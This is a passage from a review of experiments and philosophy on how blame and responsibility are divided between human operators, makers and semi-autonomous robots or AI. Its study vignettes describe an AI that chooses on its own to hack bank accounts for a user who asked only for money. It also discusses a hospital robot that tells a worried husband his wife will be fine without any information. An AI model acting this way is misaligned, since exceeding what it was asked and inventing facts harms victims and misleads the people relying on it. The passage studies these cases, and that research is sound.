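| Rating | Machine-like robot | Human-like robot | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's own responsibility for the task | 5.02 | 4.64 | Yes |
| Credit to the robot | 4.13 | 4.50 | Yes |
| Blame of the robot | 3.30 | 3.39 | No |

The robot's human-like form therefore affected credit and students' sense of their own responsibility, but had no clear effect on blame. Kawai and colleagues mistakenly cite the same experiment as showing that people blamed the human-like robot more.

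Chip's rank, set by a word in the instructions, affected blame more than a face and clothes did. Robot supervisors scored 3.83 for blame, compared with 3.07 for peers and 3.13 for subordinates, and they also got less credit. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* reports a similar effect of rank among human-like teammates.

The difference in appearance may have been too small to matter much. In a pilot study, 94 passers-by rated the human-like robot 3.69 out of 7 for human-likeness and the other 2.90, so both fell below the middle of the scale. The robot was also not autonomous. A man hidden in the next room steered it and spoke for it, so students who blamed Chip for the wrong drawer were blaming it for something he had said. About a fifth of the students who worked with a robot suspected an arrangement like this.

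Matsui and Koike compared five on-screen characters: one that looked human, one like a robot, one like a dog, one like an angel, and one with only a voice and subtitles. The 319 participants played a game in which player and character each guessed the source of a sound, such as a dropped key or coin. The game always ended in failure in the third round, when the character announced that one of them had made a mistake. Participants then rated their own responsibility and the character's from 0 to 100.

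Average ratings of the character's responsibility ranged from 41 for the angel to 52 for the robot, with no significant difference among the five characters. Players' average ratings of their own responsibility ranged from 37 with the robot to 53 with the angel, with the human-like character at 46. Only the robot and the angel differed significantly in these ratings.

Matsui and Koike conclude that human-like characters make people take more responsibility on themselves, the opposite of what Hinds and colleagues found. However, Matsui and Koike asked about a failure, while Hinds and colleagues asked about the task as a whole. The evidence for an effect of human form in the screen experiment also depends on an angel character. Matsui and Koike recruited people separately for each version of the game, and they warn that the results probably do not apply to physical robots.

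*Attributing Blame in Human-Robot Teams with Robots of Differing Appearance* (Henderson and Gillan, 2021) came closest to the problem of the scalded bystander. The study built on Furlough's, using accidents that involved a human operator and a robot worker, and showed participants both the operator and the robot. The robot's appearance ranged from simple machine to humanlike, and the study found no significant effects.

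Some evidence suggests that people blame a robot more when it looks human. Van der Woerdt and Haselager describe experiments by Bertram Malle and colleagues in which people saw drawings of a human, a humanoid and a mechanical robot, each facing a moral dilemma. People blamed the humanoid about as much as the human for breaking a social norm, and the mechanical robot much less. In those stories the robot made the decision by itself, with no operator to share the blame.

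The University of Washington's *Robots fighting wars could be blamed for mistakes on the battlefield* (2012) describes people's reactions to Robovie, a humanoid that miscounted the items they found in a scavenger hunt and denied them a $20 prize. Most argued with the robot, some accused it of lying or cheating, and 65 per cent said it was at least partly to blame. This shows that people can blame a humanoid, but not that they do so because of its human form, since the study had no less humanlike robot for comparison.

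### When a robot seems not to try

Humanlike behaviour may matter more. Van der Woerdt and Haselager showed 63 people videos of a NAO robot failing at seven tasks. In one group's videos, the robot seemed unable to do the task; for example, it dropped a toy giraffe on the way to a box. In the other group's, it seemed unwilling, and threw the giraffe away.

The researchers took this contrast between a robot that seems unable and one that seems unwilling from Bernard Weiner's theory of how people judge one another. People sympathize with a student who fails a test after studying hard but blame one who went out partying, because people can control their effort. Similarly, the robot received more blame when it seemed unwilling than when it seemed unable, with averages of 2.04 and 1.55 on a scale from 1 to 5.

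Both blame scores are low. Viewers of the unwilling robot were more disappointed, but they were no angrier and no more inclined to sell it or put it away. Surprise may also explain the difference in blame, because throwing a giraffe is less predictable than dropping one. The difference disappeared when van der Woerdt and Haselager took predictability into account. The robot's body was the same in both groups, so the experiment tests the effect of a robot's apparent behavior, not its shape.

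### Perceived agency and perceived experience

Psychologists who study how people attribute minds to things often distinguish perceived agency, which is how able something seems to plan and act, from perceived experience, which is how able it seems to sense and feel. Both are an observer's impressions of the robot, unlike an operator's sense of agency. A chess computer might score high on perceived agency and near zero on perceived experience, and a hungry puppy roughly the reverse.

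Kawai and colleagues tested how these impressions relate to cause and responsibility when the source of a failure is unclear. Fifty Japanese adults in their twenties took part, and the researchers excluded two who realised that one of their partners was an experimenter. The remaining 48 each played ten rounds with a woman, ten with a small robot called Sota and ten with a tablet computer. The researchers said that the robot and the computer used artificial intelligence and could read the player's face through a camera.

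In each round, player and partner chose at the same time whether to ask for more money or give way. The player earned these amounts, in yen:

| | Partner asks for more | Partner gives way |
|---|---|---|
| Player asks for more | −10 | +100 |
| Player gives way | +20 | 0 |

Every partner asked for more six times and gave way four times, in random order. The researchers falsely told players that earlier participants had earned 500 yen on average. A player who asked for more every time would earn 340 yen, and only one who matched all ten choices perfectly could earn more than 500. The main causes of the disappointment were therefore the random choices and the invented average, but the questionnaire covered only the player and the partner.

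Players rated each statement from 1 to 7:

| Statement about the low earnings | Human partner | Robot partner | Computer partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The partner caused them | 4.08 | 3.42 | 3.42 |
| I caused them | 4.13 | 4.67 | 4.35 |
| The partner was responsible | 3.42 | 3.02 | 3.10 |
| I was responsible | 4.17 | 4.33 | 3.88 |

None of the four ratings differed significantly among the three partners. Kawai and colleagues also subtracted each player's self-rating from the partner's rating. An overall test found that the resulting scores did not differ significantly among partners for cause (p = 0.09) or responsibility, but a follow-up comparison suggested that players saw the robot as less of a cause than the human, relative to themselves (p = 0.005). Based on the published figures, the overall test appears to have treated all the answers as coming from different people, which makes a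 difference harder to detect, while the follow-up compared each player's answers with one another. The follow-up result is plausible but needs repeating.

The players' impressions of their partners were related to their judgments in different ways:

- Human: the more a partner's perceived agency fell during the game, the more players saw her as the cause (a correlation of −0.36).
- Robot: the more agency players perceived after the game, the less they saw the robot as the cause (−0.40) or as responsible (−0.43). The more feeling they perceived, the more responsible they held it (0.34), though perceived feeling had no clear relation to cause.
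- Computer: neither impression had a significant correlation with cause or responsibility.

Kawai and colleagues suggest that players expected good decisions from a person and reacted when they didn't get them. A robot that seemed to have feelings may have appeared to act selfishly on purpose, or may have made players uneasy. The study tested neither explanation.

### Why a capable robot can seem less likely to be the cause

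Earlier research had linked higher perceived agency to more blame. In one survey that Kawai and colleagues cite, people compared two characters who had both caused a death and thought the one with more perceived agency deserved more punishment. Viewers of the giraffe videos who saw more agency in the robot also blamed it more, with a correlation of 0.82.

The conflict mostly disappears if people first decide who caused the failure and then how much blame that party deserves. A robot's apparent ability can make people less likely to conclude that it caused the failure, but lead them to blame it more if they decide it did.

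Suppose a pan falls while a cook and a robot are both reaching past it, and nobody sees which one hit it. The cook knocks something over in 5 of every 100 such reaches. A clumsy robot does so in 15, and a skilful robot in 1. If exactly one of them hit the pan, the chance that it was the robot is about 77 per cent for the clumsy robot and 16 per cent for the skilful one. An observer who knows these rates has good reason to suspect the cook when the robot is skilful.

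Then someone finds a video that shows the robot's forearm hitting the handle. The skilful robot's record no longer reduces the blame it gets, and people may judge it more harshly because it seemed able to avoid the pan. The cause is also already known in the survey about deaths and the giraffe videos.

This account fits Kawai and colleagues' data, but so does the reverse order, in which blame came first. Players rated the robot's abilities after the game, so those who had decided that it spoiled their earnings may have rated it as stupid for that reason. Their ratings from before the game did not correlate significantly with cause or responsibility, which makes the reverse order more likely.

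The difference between robot and human is also less certain than it appears from the list of correlations. Perceived agency after the game correlated with cause at −0.40 for the robot and −0.32 for the human, and only the robot correlation was significant. With 48 players, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the robot correlation runs from about −0.61 to −0.13, and the human correlation falls well within that range.

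Matsui and Koike also report correlations with agency and experience, but their scales measure different things from Kawai and colleagues'. They counted fear and pleasure as agency and memory as experience, the reverse of Kawai and colleagues' analysis. Matsui and Koike also based the correlations on the averages of just five characters.

### Who chose the harmful act

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, March 2026) reports five online studies with participants from Britain and the United States. Participants read about a user whose interaction with an AI system ended with money stolen from hacked bank accounts. The AI was software with no body. They rated the user and the AI on separate scales from 0 to 100, so they could blame one without excusing the other.

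In the second study, about 160 people each read one of three versions, which differed in what the AI decided for itself. Carro and Lagnado call this the AI's agency, though it is closer to what most roboticists call autonomy.

| Version | Blame of user | Blame of AI |
|---|---|---|
| User tells the AI to make money by hacking banks | 87 | 47 |
| User asks for money, and the AI decides to hack | 50 | 74 |
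| AI sets its own goal and decides to hack | 49 | 73 |

Ratings of cause followed the same pattern. Carro and Lagnado see an effect of autonomy in these results, but the user's conduct also changes between the first two versions. The user orders a bank robbery in the first version but makes an innocent request in the second, and would deserve less blame in the second even if the AI were equally autonomous in both. The last two versions are a better test because the user is innocent in both and only the AI's freedom increases, and blame hardly changed between them. People seem to have cared much more about who chose the harmful means than about who set the goal. In the kitchen, that would shift attention from the person who asked for tea to whoever chose the path over the pan.

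In the third study, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the instructions and a human did the hacking. Combined with the second study, this shows how people judge the same act by each party:

| Act | Blame if a human did it | Blame if an AI did it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered the hacking | 87 | 57 |
| Carried out the order | 87 | 47 |
| Asked only for money | 50 | 26 |
| Decided to hack | 94 | 74 |

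The human got 20 to 40 points more in every row. The gap was largest for following orders, probably because people assume that a human can refuse. In an earlier experiment with 513 participants, Stuart and Kneer compared a human, a group and an AI that each knowingly took the same risk of serious harm. According to Carro and Lagnado, the AI got the least blame in that experiment too.

Carro and Lagnado explain such results with a theory by the psychologist Mark Alicke, who argued that blame depends on three kinds of control: whether people chose their behaviour freely, how much it contributed to the outcome, and whether they wanted or foresaw that outcome. The operator who clicks on a cup behind a pan chooses freely, but contributes less to the spill because software plans the reach, and may not have wanted or foreseen the spill. With the joystick arm, the operator's movements lead directly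 to the spill, though the operator did not want it.

The fourth study added the AI's developer, who had either ignored a failed safety test or never run one. Participants rated the developer as a strong cause in both cases. Adding the developer lowered their ratings of the user but left those of the AI largely unchanged.

The fifth study described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, blame of the user was 28, compared with 50 when the AI was a single system. When the user had ordered the hacking, splitting the AI into two parts made little difference. If the same holds for robots, a maker could reduce the operator's blame by describing a humanoid as a planner, a balance controller and an arm controller, without changing how it works.

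The studies recruited their participants separately, and those in the second study were on average about seven years younger than those in the third and fifth. Comparisons between the studies would be firmer evidence if the participants had been chosen at random from one group.

### Words that someone else chose

People may be less ready to excuse a robot for following instructions when it speaks. In *Does the Correspondence Bias Apply to Social Robots?*, Edwards and Edwards (2022) showed 231 American adults, all supporters of legal medical marijuana, a one-minute speech for or against it. The speaker was either a stranger (a woman or a man) or the humanoid robot Pepper. Some viewers learned that the speaker had chosen the position, and others that someone had assigned it.

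They then guessed the speaker's real view, from 1 for opposition to 7 for support. For speeches against legalisation, the averages were:

| Speaker | Chose the position | Had to argue it |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.81 | 4.00 |
| Robot | 2.62 | 2.48 |

Viewers mostly ignored the fact that both speakers had been assigned a side to argue, and they linked the robot to its words more closely than they did the human. The assignment still had some effect, since viewers formed a kinder impression of the robot when it had to argue the unpopular side. The study measured beliefs about the speakers' attitudes, and blame might work differently. But it suggests a risk for robots that speak an operator's or a maker's words. A customer insulted by a humanoid may think the insult reflects the robot's own opinion, even after learning who wrote the script.

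### The robot's social identity

In *Who is responsible?*, Stedtler and Leventi (2025) argue that experiments on robot error pay too little attention to the kind of person a robot resembles. Their argument is philosophical, supported by other researchers' experiments. In one, men preferred apologetic voice assistants with female voices to those with male voices. In another, men liked male robots that refused a morally questionable command, but not female robots that did the same.

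Stedtler and Leventi worry that such reactions could carry over to people. If female-sounding machines always apologise and put things right, users may come to expect the same from women, and blame women who don't. There is evidence that behaviour towards robots affects later behaviour towards humans, but Stedtler and Leventi call for more research on stereotyping and blame in particular.

Hinds and colleagues gave their human-like robot the appearance of a white man, and all their robots had the same man's voice. People might have given different amounts of credit or blame to a version that looked and sounded like a woman. A humanoid always resembles some kind of person, so an experiment with one face cannot isolate the effect of looking human.

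### What holds up across the experiments

The best-supported finding is that people blame a machine more when they believe it chose what to do. Furlough found this for workplace accidents, Carro and Lagnado found it for bank thefts, and Kim and Hinds found a similar effect on responsibility. People still usually assign humans a substantial share of the blame. For example, a user who innocently asked an AI for money received a blame score of about 50 out of 100.

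The evidence that a human shape affects blame is weaker. Hinds and colleagues, Matsui and Koike, and Henderson and Gillan all varied the machine's appearance and found no significant effect on how much people blamed it. Their studies could have missed small effects, and none used a robot as lifelike as the android ERICA. Malle's results with drawings suggest that shape does affect blame, so it may matter more when a robot appears to make a moral choice than when it makes a mistake.

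None of these experiments varied autonomy and human form independently while measuring the operator's share of blame:

| Experiment | Autonomy varied? | Human form varied? | Operator's blame measured? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furlough and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes |
| Henderson and Gillan | Only as implied by appearance | Yes | Yes |
| Hinds and colleagues | No | Yes | No, the operator was hidden |
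| Matsui and Koike | No | Yes, on a screen | No operator |
| Kawai and colleagues | No | Yes, by type of partner | No operator |
| Carro and Lagnado | Yes | No, software only | Yes, as the user |

Crowell and colleagues independently varied the robot's form and who controlled it, using NAO and PeopleBot, but they asked about personality, not blame. Researchers could fill this gap by filming the same kitchen spill with a robot arm and with a humanoid, and telling viewers that either an operator or the robot's own software controlled the movement. Viewers would then rate how much they blamed the operator, the robot and the maker on separate scales, so that they could blame one party more without having to blame another less. The ratings must include the maker because viewers could not otherwise assign it any blame.

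Even in that experiment, participants would learn from the written scenario who was in control, which people often don't know in real encounters. Most people who talked to a human-operated robot in Barcelona thought that an AI was operating it. Bystanders who make the same mistake about a remote-controlled humanoid might blame its operator too little. Human form could therefore affect blame by changing what people believe about the robot's autonomy, even if it has no effect once they know who is in control.

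The stakes in these studies were also low. Kawai and colleagues' players missed out on a few hundred yen, and the researchers cite older work in which people assigned more responsibility when the outcome was worse. They add that people might want different kinds of responsibility, such as an apology or compensation, from a robot and from a human. Blaming a robot in a questionnaire has no consequences. A scalded bystander who has lost a month's wages may care more about who can pay than about which machine seemed careless. A jury would also hear evidence and legal instructions that no participant in these experiments received.

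## Who is morally responsible when control is shared

Philosophers usually set two conditions for moral responsibility: a person must have had enough control over what happened and known enough about what they were doing. A person whose arm is shoved into a pan by a stranger fails the control condition. A person who serves a drink without knowing that someone else poisoned it fails the knowledge condition. These conditions concern who should be held responsible, whereas experiments on blame show whom people actually hold responsible.

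### What a teleoperator controls and knows

The operator of the joystick arm normally meets both conditions. They choose every movement, could have chosen a different one, see the stove through the camera and know that pushing the stick forward moves the arm forward. If the arm hits the pan, the operator can be excused only for a specific reason, such as a blind spot or a delay on the link.

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), describes how people ordinarily divide responsibility between a machine's operator and its maker. Because the manual describes what the machine will do in normal use, the operator can predict its behavior and is responsible for the results as long as it behaves as described. If it does something else, the maker is responsible. Even a candle has an unwritten manual of this kind. People who burn down their house with a candle are responsible for the fire, but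 the maker is responsible if the candle explodes.

Remote control can also leave nobody responsible. In another of Matthias's examples, a technician on Earth drives a rover on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive, and the rover falls into a hole. Matthias holds nobody responsible for the loss, and society spreads the cost through taxes or insurance. The rover makes no decisions, so an operator can lose control because of distance and dust as well as clever software. However, an operator who chose to keep driving in the storm might still have to explain why.

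A person can owe others an explanation for a harm without deserving blame for it. *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (Himmelreich, 2019) illustrates this with a mountain rescue. A commander sends rangers to save an injured climber who will otherwise die, and everyone knows the attempt is risky. The climber and one ranger die. The commander is answerable, which means owing people an explanation and perhaps an apology, but is blameworthy only if the decision was negligent or reckless. Several disagreements about robots are partly about whether "responsible" means answerable or blameworthy.

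### Matthias's argument for a gap

Matthias then imagines a rover that learns. It stores pictures of the ground it has crossed, notes how difficult each stretch was, and uses this record to choose its route. It too falls into a hole. The operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can reply that the method was sound and that the decision depended on experience the rover gathered on Mars. Matthias calls such a case a responsibility gap, and his argument for it has roughly five steps:

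1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, and this requires being able to predict it.
2. A machine that learns while it works changes the rules it acts on, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict or control its particular actions.
3. People often cannot make up for this by supervising the machine, because it has more information than they do, works too fast or would cost too much to watch.
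4. The machine cannot be responsible either.
5. People will not give up such machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.

It follows that some harm will occur for which nobody can fairly be held responsible. Matthias says little about step 4, but *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* identifies it as a separate assumption that the whole debate depends on.

Partial autonomy weakens most of these steps. Step 1 depends on how much control is enough for responsibility, and Matthias gives no measure. The operator of the grasping arm chose the cup but not the path to it. That is probably enough control to be responsible for picking up the wrong cup, but perhaps not enough to be responsible for the pan.

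Step 2 applies best to robots that go on learning after delivery. In its automatic mode, the building robot that Chen and colleagues tested follows fixed rules that an engineer can read. A maker that trains a robot's software and then stops it from changing can at least test the version that customers will use. Testing has limits, because nobody can directly read what a neural network has learned. Matthias points out that engineers have to infer it from how the network responds to trial inputs. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* reports that some later writers trace the gap to this opacity, or to sheer complexity, whether or not the machine learns.

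Semi-autonomy affects step 3 the most, since a semi-autonomous robot has an operator by definition. But an operator who has ten robots to watch, or less than two seconds to react, may be unable to supervise in practice. Step 4 is unaffected, because a robot that does less by itself is no more fit to be blamed. Step 5 becomes much weaker. If a maker could sell a humanoid that asks for permission before reaching over a stove, it cannot claim that the only alternative was to do without humanoids.

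### Whether the gap exists

Matthias rejects the objection that makers know how well their machines work on average. He argues that even if 97 per cent of lifts run close to their best, we can't tell from that figure who is responsible when one of them fails.

Himmelreich, by contrast, thinks people can be responsible for a risk. In his main example, a commander orders an autonomous drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets, and the drone bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Under his demanding test, a commander controls an outcome if some order would bring it about in every relevantly similar situation, and it would not happen in any of them without that order. The commander does not control the bombing of those particular soldiers, because in a similar situation the drone might have attacked someone else or nobody. But the commander does control whether there is a drone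 in the region that may bomb something.

He supports this with the example of a killer who uses a machine to kill one of two victims at random. The killer does not control which victim dies, but nobody would excuse him for that. In the kitchen, the person who asks for tea controls whether the robot reaches across a hot stove at all, even though they do not control whether its forearm hits the pan.

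The comparison is less convincing when the risk is small. The killer knows that someone will die, but if the robot spills hot water once in ten thousand cups, the person who wants tea may not know this can happen. Almost anyone who switches on a machine controls whether it might do some harm, so guilt depends mainly on what they knew about the risk. Himmelreich sets the knowledge condition aside to focus on control. His argument gives good grounds for making the commander explain the order, but further facts are needed to show that the commander deserves blame.

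Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, allows that responsibility gaps can occur, but he finds it unclear when they would and sees little reason to worry about them if they do. He describes an engineer who sends out a vehicle whose behaviour she cannot predict, without trying to find or reduce the risks. The vehicle injures bystanders. The engineer is clearly responsible, and she cannot use the vehicle's unpredictability as an excuse, because it gave her a reason to take more care. A gap can therefore arise only when nobody involved was careless or malicious. Königs challenges those who believe in gaps to describe such cases and explain what is so bad about them. Even if gaps exist, people would still have a reason to be careful, because those who were careless would still be blamed, punished or required to compensate the victim.

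Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, replies that a responsibility gap that troubles nobody makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. That may be true, but Königs could drop the word "gap" and keep his point about careful people. A more practical difficulty is that Königs's test needs a standard of reasonable care. Lifts and cars have had one for decades, but when a humanoid walks around a stranger's kitchen, its maker and a victim may honestly disagree about how much testing was enough.

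Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. As Danaher (2022) summarises the argument in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, either the harm traces back to humans, who can then answer for it, or it doesn't, and it is a mistake to demand that somebody answer for it. Tigard also thinks that people can respond to a machine's failure by changing how they use it in future. *Mele's Digital Zygote* objects that repairing a faulty network does not address the risk that developers will release unsafe products.

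Ordinary life gives Tigard's view some support. *Find the Gap* points out that people constantly hold one another responsible despite gaps in knowledge and control. If such gaps always excused people, hardly anyone would be responsible for anything. But it criticises Tigard for not explaining what justifies this practice, and argues that holding people responsible helps make them more responsible. This is a reason to criticise operators and engineers even when their control was incomplete, since they can learn to be more responsible from the criticism.

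### Supervisors and other contributors

Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, argues that automated cars and military robots do act, but as part of collaborations that humans start, supervise and manage. As Danaher explains the idea, people can be responsible for what a robot does under their direction, just as they can be for what other people do under their direction, even if they do not control the immediate cause of the harm. Other writers make a similar comparison with trained animals.

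Nyholm's account suits a semi-autonomous humanoid well, because such a robot usually has a supervisor. Its weak point is the comparison with human subordinates, who can refuse an order and who share the blame when they carry it out badly. Himmelreich notes that Nyholm does not claim to offer a fully worked-out theory. Critics also doubt that a robot can collaborate with anyone the way two people carry a sofa together. If it cannot, the operator is using a complicated instrument and is responsible for using it well.

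Either way, someone has to decide which human was in charge. In the kitchen example, the operator, the maker and the person who wanted tea each had some control. Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi propose distributing responsibility among everyone whose actions helped cause the harm. Kiener (2025) argues that AI leads to an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap, because so many people are responsible.

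How far Kiener disagrees with Matthias depends on what "responsible" means. According to *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, Kiener is concerned with the obligation to explain and justify one's conduct. After the spill, the operator, the installer, the safety engineer and the manager who bought the robot could all have that obligation. If each gave a good explanation, nobody would be to blame. Spreading responsibility also carries a risk familiar from large organisations, that nobody can explain the whole even if everyone can explain their own part.

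### Different gaps and different remedies

If someone can be responsible for explaining an accident without deserving blame for it, there may be more than one kind of responsibility gap. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*. The last column of the table below lists what could help after the kitchen spill.

| Gap | What is missing | Possible remedy |
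|---|---|---|
| Culpability | A person who deserves blame | Clear duties of care for the operator and the maker |
| Moral accountability | A person who can explain why the robot did it | Records of commands and plans, and people trained to read them |
| Public accountability | An institution that explains itself to the public | Published reports on accidents |
| Active responsibility | A person who works to prevent the next accident | A named engineer with the power to change the robot |

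A remedy for one responsibility gap may not close another. For example, investigators could use a complete log to explain every movement of the forearm and still find no one who acted badly. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) also finds the single concept of a responsibility gap defective and replaces it with two, epistemic responsibility gaps and control misalignments.

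Danaher argues that some responsibility gaps are worth accepting because of tragic choices, in which two obligations conflict, neither cancels the other, and any decision leaves something wrong. An example is a doctor who can save only one of two dying patients. People can tell themselves that the choice was not tragic, accept responsibility for it and suffer, or leave it to someone else. Leaving it to another person only moves the distress to them, while leaving it to a present-day machine avoids the distress because the machine feels none. The relief lasts only if nobody then insists on tracing the blame back to a human.

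The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci disagrees. In a version of his argument that Danaher discusses, hospital managers let a machine decide how to allocate resources, and Di Nucci holds them just as responsible as if they had decided themselves. Danaher answers that a decision to delegate can be blameless even when the result is painful, and that people often should not be blamed for tragic choices anyway. He admits that organisations could use machines to avoid blame by calling every hard decision tragic. To prevent this, he wants people to discuss openly beforehand whether a choice is really tragic, and he suggests insurance funds to compensate people for unexpected harm.

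Danaher's argument concerns tragic choices, such as the one a rescue robot might make when it can reach only one of two trapped people. It excuses few of the accidents that a household or restaurant robot is likely to cause, because those are usually avoidable. A humanoid that reaches over a pan of boiling water, for example, could have gone round it.

### The proxy-control paradox

Constantinescu (2025), in *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?*, examines "GenAI avatars", which are digital or robotic copies of real individuals. They run on language models trained on the individual's data and alternate between live human operation and acting without oversight, though the robotic ones need an operator most of the time. Users of older teleoperated avatars directly controlled what the avatar did and could reasonably predict the result. Constantinescu argues that generative AI breaks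 this connection between the user and the avatar's actions, even while a person is operating it.

She distinguishes control over the steps that lead to a result (process control) from control over whether the result comes about (outcome control). Most of the teleoperated robots in an international avatar competition had trouble with a task involving a screw, and one finalist team proposed shared control for it. The operator would move the robot towards the object, and the robot would line up its own hand and tool. The operator would give up control over the tool's angle but be more likely to finish the job. Chen and colleagues' novices made the same trade when they let the building robot align the drill.

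To gain more control over the outcome they want, people have to give the avatar's software control over the process. Constantinescu calls this trade the proxy-control paradox, a special case of what Di Nucci calls the control paradox, in which people increase their control by giving some of it up. For example, an avatar that translates its user's words as they are spoken lets the user address a foreign audience, but the user cannot choose or check the translation.

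The paradox produces one half of what she calls the proxy gap. Nobody fully controls what the avatar does, because the software adjusts its words, gestures and posture in real time. The other half comes from the philosopher Paula Sweeney, who argued that nobody really knows whether an avatar in a new situation will decide as the person it represents would. The user can therefore fail both the control condition and the knowledge condition. Yet the user is the obvious person to blame, because the avatar has the user's face, voice and name.

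Constantinescu compares this with flying. When a plane crashes on autopilot, investigators first find out what happened. The pilots may be to blame if they misread a warning or relied on the autopilot in conditions where they knew it made errors, but not if it simply malfunctioned. She expects people to skip the investigation when an avatar causes harm. Users may skip it too and blame themselves. In an experiment by Laura Aymerich-Franch and colleagues, participants experienced a humanoid's body as if it were their own. The robot then insulted someone in the participant's voice, without the participant's input. Participants felt guilty and wanted to apologise.

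She does not conclude that users are never responsible. The person whom an avatar represents can still answer for what it does if four conditions hold:

- Understanding: the user knows and accepts that the software will shape, and often take over, what the avatar says and does.
- Personalisation: the software has learned from the user's own data, values and goals. Any additional data come from exemplary behaviour in similar situations, and the user was free to choose a different system.
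- Veto: the user can prevent an action, both at the start and at particular points along the way. This does not require direct control of every small movement.
- Outcome: the avatar really does give the user more control over the result, it has not malfunctioned, and the company behind it has disclosed the risks.

Understanding and personalisation serve the knowledge condition, and the other two serve the control condition. Constantinescu regards the four as a minimum. If they are not met, the blame may belong to the organisation that developed or deployed the avatar, or to nobody. For example, an employee who must use whatever system the employer bought does not meet the personalisation condition. She concludes that semi-autonomous avatars are preferable to fully autonomous ones, because a person who is partly in control has a better chance of meeting all four.

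In this argument, having more outcome control means getting the intended result more often. It does not mean having more control over side effects, which will probably account for most of the harm that avatars do. Constantinescu's own example from diplomacy shows the difference. At a summit in 1987, Ronald Reagan described himself and Mikhail Gorbachev as "adversaries". The American interpreter thought the direct Russian equivalent sounded too close to "disgusting" and said "competitors" instead, which Gorbachev received well. An avatar that translated the word literally would have delivered Reagan's message exactly but might have insulted Gorbachev. Deciding whether Reagan was responsible for the insult would require knowing whether he had any control over how his words would come across. The outcome condition would be more useful if it covered foreseeable side effects as well as the intended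 result.

### A humanoid that represents nobody in particular

Many humanoids have a face and a name that belong to no real person. Sweeney's problem does not arise for these robots, because there is no individual whose decisions they ought to match. The personalisation condition makes no sense for them as it stands, and nobody risks being blamed merely for looking and sounding like the robot.

An anonymous humanoid involves the same trade-off between process and outcome control as a personal avatar, because the trade-off depends on how the operator and the software divide the work. An operator who tells either one to fetch a cup gives up control of the path. The conditions of understanding, veto and outcome apply almost unchanged to the operator of an anonymous humanoid. Suitability for the job could replace personalisation. The software would then need to have learned from the kind of work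 the operator requests and passed tests on it.

A humanoid may also represent an organisation. A robot in a hotel's uniform speaks for the hotel, which chose the system, decided what it may say and can withdraw it. If anyone has the same relationship to this robot as a user has to a personal avatar, it is probably the hotel, not the operator on shift.

Constantinescu fears that the person behind an avatar will get too much blame, but the people behind an anonymous humanoid could easily get too little. Observers may mistake words assigned to the robot for its own opinion, as with Pepper, or a human operator for an AI, as in Barcelona.

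### The calming-words case

Suppose an operator supervises several humanoids, including one at a hospital reception desk in another building. A man is shouting because nobody will tell him how his wife's operation is going. The operator selects "calm the visitor". The robot walks over, lowers its voice and says, "She's going to be fine. Go home and get some rest." It has no information about her. The man goes home, and his wife dies before he can get back.

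The operator chose the goal but not the words. The instruction was reasonable, and in a sense it worked, since the man calmed down. Whether the operator knew enough depends on facts missing from the story, such as whether the robot had made promises like this before.

Matthias would probably see a gap, since neither the operator nor the maker could have predicted that sentence. But a maker that builds a robot to calm people in hospitals can predict that it will sometimes reassure them without grounds. Under Königs's test, somebody would therefore be to blame if the maker carelessly failed to check what the robot says to frightened relatives, if the hospital carelessly failed to ask for such a check, or if the operator carelessly sent the robot over after hearing it invent good news the week before. On Himmelreich's view, the operator has to justify sending a machine to a frightened man whatever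 it went on to say, but deserves blame only if there was evidence that sending it was a bad idea. If everyone took proper care, Tigard's reasoning implies that the widower is wrong to want a culprit and that the hospital should concentrate on changing the robot.

Nyholm's comparison with human supervisors shows the hardest part of the case. If the operator had sent a new receptionist who said exactly the same thing, most of the blame would fall on the receptionist, who knew she had no news, and perhaps a little on the operator as her supervisor. The robot cannot bear the receptionist's share, and adding it to the operator's would be unfair because the operator did the same thing in both versions. If no one bears that share, there is a responsibility gap of the kind Matthias described.

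A better answer is that much of the receptionist's share goes to the hospital and the maker, because they chose to give a job that needs judgement to a machine that lacked it, and that choice distinguishes the two versions. How much blame they deserve depends on how carefully they chose. If they had tested the robot thoroughly with worried relatives and it had never said anything like this, some of the receptionist's share might belong to nobody, as with the rover in the sandstorm.

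Danaher's defence of gaps does not help here, because the choice was not tragic. "I don't know how she is, but I'll find someone who does" would have been honest, and might well have calmed the man. Constantinescu's conditions, adapted to an anonymous robot, mostly count against holding the operator responsible:

- Understanding: this depends on whether anyone had told the operator that the robot may invent facts to comfort people.
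- Suitability: if the software learned to calm people from complaints about late parcels, it was not suitable for a hospital.
- Veto: the robot needs about three seconds to say the words, and the operator is watching other robots. A stop button cannot take back a sentence that the man has already heard.
- Outcome: the operator got a calm visitor but had no control over what the visitor would believe or do next.

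The hospital could give the operator a real veto by having the robot wait for approval before each reply, as in some of the experiments that Wang and colleagues reviewed. An operator who approved "She's going to be fine" would have read the sentence, been able to stop it and had every reason to know that it was unfounded, so both conditions for responsibility would hold. But waiting for approval would slow the conversation, and an operator who approves hundreds of replies in a shift may stop reading them. The hospital or the maker could instead prevent the robot from talking about patients at all, which the operator probably has no power to do.

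The widower may also want an apology. The robot could produce one, but *Should Care Robots Answer?* holds that answering for something requires sincerity and an orientation toward moral standards. A fluent apology is poor evidence of either. A person could apologise in the robot's place. *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* considers whether people can take on responsibility for harm done by AI just by saying that they do. An apology from the hospital's director might mean a lot to the widower, especially if the director also had the power to change the robot.

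### Myths about humanoids

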